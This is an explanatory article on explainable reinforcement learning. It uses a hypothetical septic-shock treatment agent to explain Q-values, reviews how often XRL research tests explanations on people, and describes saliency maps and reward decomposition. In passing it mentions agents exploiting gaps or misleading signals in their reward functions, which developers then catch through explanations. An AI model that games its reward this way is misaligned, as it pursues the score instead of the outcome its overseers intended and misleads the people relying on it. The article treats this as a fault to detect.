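# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to the people who need to understand them

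## Reinforcement learning agents and the people who need them explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program (the *agent*) takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Go, move robots and control traffic signals. Such an agent learns its rules instead of getting them from a programmer, and if a neural network holds those rules, people can't simply read them.

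Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making the behaviour of these agents understandable to people. It belongs to the wider field of explainable AI, which developed around classifiers, systems that take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, traces much of that field's character to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that emphasised classifiers. XRL came later, and Puiutta and Veith knew of no earlier overview of it when they wrote *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

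Puiutta and Veith also accused XRL researchers of too often forgetting the person who is supposed to understand the explanation. Understanding this criticism requires knowing what these agents compute and who might want to ask about it.

### An agent in intensive care

An intensive care unit might install an agent to advise doctors on treating septic shock. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It becomes septic shock when intravenous fluids alone no longer keep blood pressure up and doctors have to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

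Every four hours, the hypothetical agent processes the patient's chart and recommends either more fluid or the vasopressor. One night it recommends the vasopressor for a 64-year-old woman, but the doctor on duty had been about to order more fluid.

Real systems come close to this. Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, sorts the patient into one of 750 states, and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an agent for a narrower task in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). Every hour, it recommends whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor,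 in a patient who already receives norepinephrine.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually write such a task down as a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ is everything the agent has to go on at one moment. In the sepsis data behind *medR* (2026), a state consists of 46 features, among them age, heart rate and blood lactate. The *action* $a$ is what the agent can do about it. There are 25 actions in *medR*, five levels of fluid combined with five of vasopressor, where the invented agent has two. A *transition function* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. (The "Markov" part is the assumption that nothing further back matters, which for a patient is a lot to assume.)

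The last ingredient is the *reward function* $R(s,a)$, which someone has to write and which gives the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Kalimouttou and colleagues built theirs from death in hospital, changes in lactate, blood pressure, a score for organ failure and the dose of norepinephrine, and multiplied each by a coefficient they had fixed beforehand.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can name a single action, $\pi(s) = a$, or give every action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The agent's task is to find the policy that brings in the most reward over time, and the usual measure of that is the cumulative discounted reward, or *return*:

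$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discounted return is the reward now, plus the next reward times $\gamma$, plus the one after that times $\gamma$ squared, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ normally lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Kalimouttou and colleagues used 0.99 with one-hour steps, so a reward 24 hours away keeps 79% of its weight. They also ran their analysis with 0.90, which reduces that to 8%.

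The *Q-value* attaches a return to a particular choice:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

This is the total future reward, discounted as above and averaged over possible futures, that the agent receives if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. It is usually described as the reward the agent "expects", but the word implies no belief on the agent's part. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the same average when the policy also picks the first action.

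To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose fluid would bring a reward of 2 over the next four hours and leave the woman in a state worth 5, while the vasopressor would bring a reward of 1 and leave her in a state worth 7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of fluid is $2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 6.5$ and that of the vasopressor is $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$. The agent therefore recommends the vasopressor, even though fluid brings a higher reward over the next four hours. If $\gamma$ were below 0.5 and the state values stayed the same, it would recommend fluid.

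An agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it starts from guesses and corrects them step by step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. This is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of it is corrected. If the old estimate for the vasopressor was 7.0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the reward plus the discounted value comes to 7.3, the new estimate is 7.03. Once the estimates have settled, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A table can hold the Q-values for 750 states. For much larger problems a neural network approximates them, so even the developers cannot look them up in a table.

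### What makes these choices hard to explain

When a program labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, a reasonable explanation can point to a patch of the image. The same technique partly works on a reinforcement learning agent. It can show that blood pressure and lactate had the most influence on tonight's recommendation, but the doctor already knew that the blood pressure was low. As Baier and colleagues note, the technique doesn't explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent would deal with what comes next. In the worked example, the agent recommends the vasopressor because of the difference between 7 and 5, and those figures are about states that the patient has not yet reached.

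Q-values also depend on the agent's later choices, because they are calculated as if someone will follow its policy from then on. If the doctor accepts the vasopressor now but returns to ordinary practice at the next four-hour mark, the 7.3 no longer describes the patient's expected outcome. The X-ray label does not depend on later decisions in this way.

Few people would dispute a classifier's goal, which is to get the label right. An agent's goal is set by its reward function, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much judgment that function can hide. The weights in a composite reward settle questions of timing, severity and trade-offs. A reward for short hospital stays can favour sending people home too early. So a doctor who rejects a recommendation may find no fault with the agent's calculations but want something different for the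 patient.

How an agent learned also makes it harder to explain. A reinforcement learning agent has to explore by trying actions it does not yet rate as best, and what it ends up doing depends partly on what it tried. Nobody can allow that in intensive care, so most healthcare agents learn from old records, as Zhao explains. Past doctors did the exploring, for reasons the records only partly capture. An agent may then recommend a rare treatment in the cases where the data least support that choice. An honest explanation of why it recommended a vasopressor might have to mention that very few similar patients received one.

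An accurate explanation of why an agent recommends a drug does not show that the drug will help, as the vasopressin agent illustrates. In data from hospitals outside the system where it had learned, the agent would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the agent's rule had lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.81), but that figure also comes from records, and Kalimouttou and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between patients could distort it. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) summarises a randomised trial, reported in November 2026, in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The trial weakens the case for the earlier starts that the rule also favoured, but it does not settle whether the rule picks the right patients.

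People also tend to treat agents as if they had minds. Baier and colleagues observe that everyday users do this more readily with systems that make a series of decisions, and that explanations may therefore need to refer to intentions, beliefs and capabilities. Such language is convenient but risky, because a nurse might say that the agent "wants to protect the kidneys" when the reward function contains no term for kidneys.

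### Who would ask, and what

Baier and colleagues list three things one might explain about a reinforcement learning agent: its sequence of decisions and what led to it, the algorithm, and the environment as the agent represents it, including states and rewards. Which of these matters depends on who is asking.

When an agent recommends a vasopressor rather than fluid, the doctor on duty wants to know why, what should happen over the next few hours if the patient gets it, and which change in her condition would reverse the advice. The agent's developer, reviewing the logs a month later, worries instead that the agent may be exploiting a gap in the reward function to collect points in a way no one intended, or reacting to a quirk in how nurses enter the data.

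The hospital's managers are less concerned with one patient than with whether a policy that performed well elsewhere will work on their wards. Zhao notes that a treatment policy that has passed its tests in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping. A regulator would ask who chose the objective, what evidence supports the policy, and whether the explanations on the doctor's screen match what the agent computes.

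The patient might ask what the treatment is for and whether a machine decided on it. She might also care about something the reward function leaves out, such as her condition if she survives. Nagendran and colleagues write that clinicians, AI researchers and regulators all demand explanations of medical AI, but they do not mention patients in that sentence.

### Explanation and interpretation, stakeholder and recipient

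All five are *stakeholders*, meaning people who build, deploy, use or regulate the system, or whom it affects. A *recipient* is someone who gets an explanation. The woman in the bed has the most at stake, but she is unconscious. If she recovers, the doctor may give her a short explanation or none. A list of stakeholders is therefore a poor guide to who will read an explanation, and a developer who tests explanations only on recipients may miss what other stakeholders would have wanted to know.

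An *explanation* is what someone provides, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of features. An *interpretation* is what the recipient makes of it. Nagendran and colleagues' experiment with the AI Clinician illustrates how widely the two can differ. The explanation was a list of the five features on which the patient was closest to the average member of the state to which the system had assigned them. This list explains why the system assigned the patient to that state, but not why a given dose is best for patients in it. Several doctors commented afterwards that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible, which suggests that they had read the list as a medical argument for the dose.

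Authors use the word *interpretability* in conflicting senses. Puiutta and Veith quote two definitions that the computer scientist Been Kim helped write. One, written with Finale Doshi-Velez, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. The other calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. A system could meet the first definition but not the second if people found its explanations understandable but still predicted its behavior incorrectly. Other authors treat the word as a synonym for transparency. Saulières applies it to the form of the policy itself, so a short set of rules is interpretable even if nobody has tried to read it.

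Puiutta and Veith propose a single definition to end the confusion. They define interpretability as the ability to extract explanations and present them so that non-expert users can understand them and ultimately predict the model's behaviour. "Interpretation" in this sense is done by the provider, who extracts the explanation and presents it suitably, rather than by the recipient. Under this definition, an agent whose explanations only engineers can follow would not count as interpretable, however accurate those explanations were.

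### Puiutta and Veith's argument

The same concern for the non-expert runs through the survey's abstract, discussion and conclusion. Puiutta and Veith do not number their steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. XRL methods neglect the recipient of the explanation.
2. Recipients, above all non-experts, need explanations suited to them.
3. Other disciplines hold knowledge that is needed to supply such explanations.
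4. Therefore XRL needs interdisciplinary work.

The first premise rests on their reading of the methods they had collected, most of which were presented without any test on ordinary users. For the second, they call for "context-awareness", meaning that explanations should adapt to a user's experience, education, culture, knowledge of the domain and goals. They support the third with research on how people explain things to one another. People who ask "why X?" usually want to know why X happened rather than some alternative Y, as the doctor did when asking about the vasopressor. Laypeople seem to find answers that address this contrast more intuitive. In the conclusion, they name the partners as AI and machine learning, psychology, philosophy, and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers).

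Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone can check the first by counting papers. The second is about people, so testing it requires experiments that give different recipients different explanations. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because neglecting the recipient would do little harm if one good explanation served the doctor, the developer and the patient equally well. The important word in the third premise is "needed". Psychologists may know a great deal about explanation, but the conclusion follows only if computer scientists could not learn what they need just as well by testing their explanations on users themselves.

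## Whether explanations of these agents neglect their recipients

### The count behind the charge

Puiutta and Veith searched Google Scholar for "explainable reinforcement learning" and for variants with words such as "transparent" and "understandable". They checked the results for relevance and followed up citations and reference lists. They included only papers from 2010 to 2020 and called the resulting list non-exhaustive.

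They then sorted the methods by two questions from a general survey of explainable AI. The first was whether a method explains the whole policy (*global*) or a single decision (*local*). The second was whether the policy is simple enough to read directly (*intrinsic*) or needs a separate analysis after training (*post-hoc*). Neither question concerns who will read the explanation. A tool for engineers and a tool for patients could be in the same cell of the table, so the sorting could not have revealed any neglect of recipients.

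As evidence of neglect, Puiutta and Veith report in their discussion section that five of thirteen selected methods came with an evaluation of whether non-experts were satisfied with them or found them useful. Three of those five also offered contrastive explanations ("why X rather than Y"). (The table lists fifteen methods, so the share with such an evaluation is either 38% or 33%.) They support the broader claim that developers of explanations too often neglect their audience by citing Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 about explainable systems in general. Puiutta and Veith did not count how many XRL papers drew on psychology or philosophy. This is weak evidence about a whole field, but later reviewers have counted more papers.

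### Later counts

In *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Wells and Bednarz (2021) narrowed 520 search results from four digital libraries to 25 papers, all from 2017 to 2019. Seventeen of the papers included no user tests of their approach. Some of the others did not report how many people took part, where they came from or whether they knew any machine learning.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) drew a representative sample of 49 papers from 92 candidates and found that 12 included user studies. The largest count comes from the version of Saulières's survey that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2026, in which 55 of 238 papers included a user study to evaluate the method they proposed. Saulières selected papers only up to 2024, so the count does not cover the past two years.

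| Review | Papers counted | Papers with a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 13 (or 15) | 5 (non-experts only) | 33–38% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Milani and colleagues | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Saulières | 238 | 55 | 23% |

No review found user studies in more than about four out of ten papers, and the share is close to a quarter in the two largest samples. Each review selected its papers differently, so the falling percentages don't show that researchers are losing interest in users. The four results also aren't independent, because Saulières took papers from twelve earlier surveys, including those by the other three teams in the table.

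A count of user studies also doesn't show what the researchers measured. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) covered work from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether an explanation improves people's decisions.

### Why so few papers involve the recipient

Reviewers have suggested several causes, and most of the suggestions are informed guesses.

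Many XRL methods began as tools for explaining image classifiers. Researchers adapt them by treating the state as the image and the chosen action as the label, then finding which parts of the state mattered for the action. About half of the works in Milani and colleagues' table explain an agent through the features of its current state. Saulières counted 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions, and suspects that this imbalance comes from work on classifiers, which researchers explain either one decision at a time or as a whole. But a doctor who asks what should happen over the next few hours is asking about a sequence of actions.

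The popularity of saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of the input that most affected the agent's choice, also reflects this borrowing from classifiers. They work only for agents whose state is an image, so they can't explain the sepsis agent, whose state is a list of measurements. They also fit Moll and Dorsch's definition of a "supportive" explanation, one that leaves people to infer the reasoning from a visual or textual cue. But saliency maps have been tested with people. In a study that Wells and Bednarz describe, Iyer and colleagues gave students maps that marked whole objects on the screen of a Pac-Man game, and the maps significantly improved the students' predictions of the agent's next move. Borrowing from classifiers therefore accounts better for explanations that don't answer the recipient's question than for the shortage of tests.

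Another suggested cause is that researchers write for people like themselves. The software designer Alan Cooper argued that programs frustrate their users because programmers design them to their own taste, which he called "the inmates running the asylum". In 2017 Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg applied the phrase to explainable AI, arguing that most researchers in the field were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. An author who reads heat maps every day may exclude the nurse unintentionally, by never wondering whether she can read them. As Wells and Bednarz report, Miller and colleagues reviewed 23 articles on explainable AI and found that experiments on human behaviour were rare and that few authors used existing research on how people select, present and evaluate explanations.

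Those articles were about machine learning in general, but there are signs of the same habit in XRL. In most of the papers with user studies, Wells and Bednarz found explanations that only experts could digest. The developers of DQNViz, a tool for inspecting an agent that plays the video game *Breakout*, tested it with three deep-learning experts who had also helped to design it. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and linked methods to the questions stakeholders ask, but Bekkemoen's abstract gives reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners as its examples of stakeholders. (A literature review has researchers for readers, so this is only a hint.)

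The choice of what to measure also matters. *Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the agent computes or does, and a computer can score it quickly. Liu and colleagues, whose method Puiutta and Veith present in detail, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network's Q-values. They measured how closely the tree's predictions matched the network's and how well the tree played on its own. Their tree matched the network better than some rival trees did, with fewer leaves (the end points where a tree gives its answer). Puiutta and Veith accept that fewer leaves make a tree easier to understand, which is plausible, but the study is not among the five they credit with an evaluation by non-experts.

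Milani and colleagues also recommend measuring the mental effort an explanation demands and whether it gives a particular audience any insight, though they concede that both are hard to quantify. Saulières lists four metrics proposed by Rosenfeld: the performance gap between the agent and its simplified copy, the copy's simplicity, the number of elements in the explanation, and the stability of the explaining method. None of them requires a human reader. Fidelity is worth measuring, since a fluent but false explanation can do harm, but a high score can look like proof that someone has understood.

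Most of the agents that researchers choose to explain have no stakeholders. Sixteen of the 25 papers Wells and Bednarz reviewed took their examples from video games, and five used grid worlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from square to square. Only two dealt with self-driving vehicles, which surprised the reviewers because many of the papers cited such vehicles as a reason for the research. DeepMind's success with Atari had made games popular, and a small game keeps the number of possible states and actions manageable. But no patients or regulators need to understand a Pac-Man agent, so researchers who want to test an explanation of its behaviour have to recruit stand-ins. They have used students and workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

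This cause seems to be one of the stronger ones, because it would affect even researchers who care a great deal about recipients. It is also hard to remove, since someone who wants to learn what intensive-care doctors need from an explanation must first have an agent that advises on intensive care.

Finally, testing explanations on people costs money, although the payments to participants can be small. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recruited 81 adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. They predicted what an agent would do and rated the explanations they saw, which took about ten minutes. Each received $3.75, or roughly $300 in total. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, held sessions of about an hour with seven developers and seven end users and gave each a $15 gift card, or $210 in all. The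 researchers' time needed to design a study, obtain ethical approval and build something for participants to look at costs far more, and intensive-care doctors are harder to recruit than Prolific users.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Saulières also found that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another XRL method. (The same number of papers include user studies, but this is a separate count.) Many such comparisons need no participants. Xiong and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark that scores methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. If the cost of recruiting people were the main obstacle, these comparisons should be much more common than user studies. Their rarity suggests that an XRL paper can succeed by presenting a new method, even without evidence that it works better than an old one.

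### Ten practitioners on the tools they use

If researchers build explanations for people like themselves, developers at least should be satisfied with them. Wu and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who frequently use XRL. Their work covered recommender systems, game AI, a wind farm, self-driving vehicles and reinforcement learning research. Each interview lasted 30 minutes and covered the person's goals, usual tools, general attitude and suggestions. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then discussed them until they agreed.

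The practitioners wanted to catch abnormal decisions, find the limits of their algorithms, and help end users trust an agent appropriately. Some had succeeded. One team's self-driving vehicle kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the agent was treating the roundabout as an intersection with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another developer used a saliency map to find that an agent playing *StarCraft II* was responding to irrelevant background. The developer suspected a misleading reward and fixed the problem.

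There were also many complaints, which Wu and colleagues sorted into four "pitfalls", including one they named *simplism*. A developer had converted a neural network into a decision tree, which is easier to read but can't represent everything the network does. The tree produced remarks such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" for simple moves, which the developer called useless, and its explanations of sophisticated moves were plainly wrong.

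The researchers use the term *parochialism* for explanations that fail outside familiar situations. One practitioner's tool worked on the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in all games, because it assumed that every feature of the state could be represented as yes or no.

The most worrying complaint concerns tools that learn from explanations written by human observers. Wu and colleagues call this pitfall *subjectivism*. One such tool reported that a car had accelerated because a traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer did not believe the policy could reason that way and suspected the car had been on a downhill road. A developer who believes such an explanation attributes the observer's intelligence to the agent and will look for faults in the wrong place.

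The remaining pitfall, *formalism*, is giving explanations that are too abstract or mathematical. A developer who showed saliency maps to end users had to explain each time how the maps worked. Even people who knew how they worked could not easily tell how the highlighted elements had influenced the decision. In this case the tool's recipient was the developer, who had to interpret it for everyone else.

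Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are. All ten people used XRL frequently, so the sample excludes anyone who had tried it and given up. The researchers also had a stake in the result, because they were building a rival tool, LangXRL, and the four pitfalls closely match its selling points. In their test, the seven developers spotted 87% of the driving decisions that the researchers had secretly altered when using LangXRL, and 66% when using an older method. But LangXRL had an interactive display and the older method supplied only plain text, so the display may account for some of the difference.

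Even so, the interviews weaken the argument that XRL neglects laypeople only because it serves engineers so well. Engineers who rely on these tools find them useful for some faults and misleading for others.

### How much of the charge survives

Developers are legitimate recipients of explanations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers two developer tasks that use explanations: refining policies and making agents robust against adversarial attack. An engineer tracing collisions in roundabouts needs detail that would overwhelm a passenger. Puiutta and Veith's definition of interpretability excludes such an engineer. Their count of five methods covers only evaluations by non-experts, so it would omit a tool that suited engineers perfectly if nobody had tried it on laypeople.

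The label "non-expert" is imprecise. The doctor on duty is an expert in sepsis but a layperson in reinforcement learning, and Suresh and colleagues' framework of stakeholder knowledge describes this kind of difference.

This objection applies less to the later counts. Saulières counts user studies of any kind and includes developers and domain experts among the possible users. The other 183 papers report no user study of their method, whether with patients, doctors or engineers. Even if a tool is meant for developers, researchers still have to show that developers can use it.

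A more serious objection is that a paper proposing a method need not include a user study. Another team can test the method later, perhaps better, since it has less reason to want a success. For example, HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, produces a *policy summary*, a small selection of situations that shows how an agent behaves overall. Saulières reports that Pierson and colleagues later ran a user study comparing HIGHLIGHTS with graphs of the agent's behaviour and with combinations that included saliency maps. A single study like this can inform everyone who uses the methods, so the share of methods that someone has tested may be higher than the 23% found for papers.

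Whether a paper needs to involve people also depends on its claims. Kazak and colleagues built Verily, a system that checks whether an agent can ever break a stated requirement and, if it can, produces an example of the failure. Whether that example is correct is a matter of logic and can be checked without volunteers. Verma and colleagues developed a method that turns a policy into a short computer program, and they described the result as "human readable source code", which is a claim about people. When Wells and Bednarz reviewed the work, no one had tested how well users could understand the programs or whether the programs helped with debugging. Leaving such tests to other researchers is justified only if someone eventually does them.

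The opposite objection is that the counts are too generous, because a user study does not prove that anyone thought about the recipient. Some studies measure whether participants *believe* an explanation is useful, but Milani and colleagues point out that researchers must also find out whether it *is* useful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) similarly criticize subjective ratings and call for objective measures of what people do. A study can also recruit the wrong people. Eighty-one adults on Prolific can show whether an explanation of a map-navigation agent makes sense to the general public, but they don't have to make any decisions with it, and nothing happens to them if the agent is wrong.

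Conversely, authors can pay attention to recipients without running a study. Sridharan and Meadows designed a robot whose explanations a person can adjust for abstraction, detail and length, which makes sense only if recipients differ. *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders*, a review about future mobile networks, treats legal authorities and end users as groups with their own goals and practices. Such work is evidence against total neglect, but it does not show that its intended recipients would understand the explanations.

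User studies are therefore an imperfect sign of attention to recipients. Counting them leaves out separate evaluations and thoughtful designs, and it includes studies that asked the wrong people or measured only satisfaction. No reviewer has counted how many papers name an intended recipient and then test the explanation on someone of that kind, which would settle the matter. That number might be well below 55 in 238, because a paper would need more than a user study to qualify.

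The premise holds only in a narrower form than Puiutta and Veith's abstract gives it. Most XRL papers published up to 2024 propose explanations without testing whether anyone understands them, and researchers who do run tests rarely measure whether the explanations help people make better decisions. This is true for developers as well as the public, so the neglect is not specific to non-experts. It is also unclear how many of the untested explanations would have worked.

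## What each form of explanation tells its recipient

A doctor who asks why the agent recommended a vasopressor could get a heat map, a bar chart, a sentence about causes, an altered patient record, a set of other cases or a flow chart. Researchers compute each of these differently, so each answers a different question about the recommendation.

For the 64-year-old woman with septic shock, let more fluid have a Q-value of 1.5 and the vasopressor 3.0, so the agent recommends the vasopressor. These numbers are invented and replace the Q-values of 6.5 and 7.3 used earlier. An ordinary Q-learning agent computes only these two totals for the choice, and they don't show why the vasopressor scores higher.

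### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, computed saliency maps by damaging the image on purpose. They blurred a small patch of a game frame, fed the network the original and the blurred version, and recorded how far its output moved. Repeating this across the frame gives every patch a score:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

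Here $I_{1:t}$ is the series of frames up to now, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same series with the latest frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ stands for the network's raw scores for all the actions. The bigger the change, the brighter the patch. A second map does the same for the estimated value of the state. (Earlier researchers had covered patches with grey squares, but a grey square adds an edge and a colour of its own.)

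The formula squares the difference, which removes its sign. A bright patch therefore means that the output depends on that part of the screen, but not whether that part counted for or against the chosen action. The formula also adds up changes in the scores of all actions, not just the one being explained. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method, SARFA, that focuses on that one action. For a chess program, SARFA removes one piece at a time and rates the piece as important only if its removal affects the move in question much more than the other moves.

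Developers can learn a good deal from saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at *Pong* more than 95% of the time. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen. But just before the winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent and would probably fail against another.

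That conclusion goes well beyond what the map shows. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with additional evidence. They then tested a popular claim about *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the map should also highlight a tunnel on the other side of the wall. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the map did not highlight the tunnel in its new position. They recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses.

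A developer can apply the same procedure to the sepsis agent's list of measurements by changing one at a time, which produces a ranking instead of a picture. Suppose blood pressure ranks first for the woman and the total fluid she has received ranks second. The doctor still can't tell whether the fluid total matters because more fluid would harm her lungs or because patients who had received a lot of fluid were sicker to begin with. Changing one measurement alone can also produce an impossible patient, such as one whose blood pressure has collapsed while everything that normally changes with it has stayed the same.

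Even a perfect ranking would not reveal what the vasopressor is for. A second agent could be penalised for days on a ventilator instead of fluid overload and still have the same Q-values as the first for every possible patient. Its rankings would be identical, because the procedure uses only inputs and outputs. But the first agent would be recommending the drug to avoid overload, and the second to get patients off ventilators sooner. The purpose lies in the rewards that make up each Q-value, which the procedure does not use.

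### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition makes those rewards visible. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the observation that many reward functions are already sums of meaningful parts, which the agent normally receives as a single number. If $C$ is the set of reward types, then

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

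Each $Q_c$ is a Q-value that counts rewards of one type only. To explain why it chose $a_1$ over $a_2$, one subtracts type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the designers of the sepsis agent used three reward types. The totals of 1.5 and 3.0 might then break down like this (all figures invented):

| Reward type | Fluid | Vasopressor | Vasopressor minus fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
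| Survival | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Organ damage | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Fluid overload | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |

The vasopressor scores 0.5 worse on both survival and organ damage. The agent chooses it because it avoids 2.5 points of fluid overload, more than the two losses combined. Few people would have guessed this from the recommendation alone, and someone who assumed that the agent had picked the drug as the better option for survival would have been wrong.

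A developer would look at the size of the overload penalty first. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, the Q-value is the same weighted sum of the component Q-values, as long as the policy stays fixed. So the developer can multiply the overload row by a weight $w$ and see when the advice would flip. Fluid scores $4.5-3.0w$ and the vasopressor $3.5-0.5w$, and the two are equal at $w=0.4$. If the designers had given overload less than 40% of its present weight, fluid would have come out ahead. (This is only a first estimate, because an agent retrained with the new weight would follow a different policy, and every figure in the table would change.)

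The doctor can check the overload row against the patient's condition. If an ultrasound scan shows that her lungs are clear and her heart is coping, the doctor may judge that the agent has overestimated the danger and give fluid. If her lungs are already wet, the chart supports the recommendation. The survival row is easier to misread. Its scores are discounted reward on a scale the designers chose, so 5.5 does not mean a 55% chance of living, and losing half a point does not mean that chance falls by half a percentage point.

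The woman, or her daughter while she is unconscious, could learn that the drug was meant to spare her from too much fluid, even though it was somewhat worse for the other two aims. This is a real reason in plain words, but the chart doesn't show what the drawback means for her chances. It also has no row for whether she will be able to live at home afterwards, which may be what she cares about most.

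With many reward types the chart gets crowded, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, plus the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show that every one of those advantages was necessary. In this example, overload alone (+2.5) outweighs the combined disadvantages (1.0). Since it is the only advantage in the set, one disadvantage is enough to show that it was needed. Survival and organ damage tie at 0.5, and the method breaks ties by lexicographic order. If that means alphabetical order, the explanation includes organ damage and leaves out survival. A developer may not mind the omission, but a doctor would want to know that the agent rates the drug lower on survival.

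The components are also only as good as the way the agent learned them. An older method, HRA, trains each component separately, as if all later actions will serve that component alone. For the sepsis agent, the survival row would then assume that doctors go on to do whatever is best for survival, and the overload row would assume that they go on to do whatever keeps fluid down. No patient could receive both treatments. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action that is best overall and use it to update every component:

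$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)-Q_c(s,a)\right],\quad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

With tables of Q-values, this provably converges to the correct components. In a small grid world, an agent trained with HRA stood right below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its "gold" component was calculated as if the agent could still go and collect some gold bars, and its "treasure" component as if the agent would take the treasure. The sum of the two was highest for walking into the wall.

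*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a subtler version of this problem. The agent played a strategy game and learned its components while still trying random actions, some of which hit its own side. Its charts therefore showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, although the finished agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option.

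Developers gain the most from these explanations. In *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which an agent lands a rocket, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, small extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. They also noticed positive scores for reward types that can only be negative, an error that a single total would have hidden, and traced it to the software that adjusts the network.

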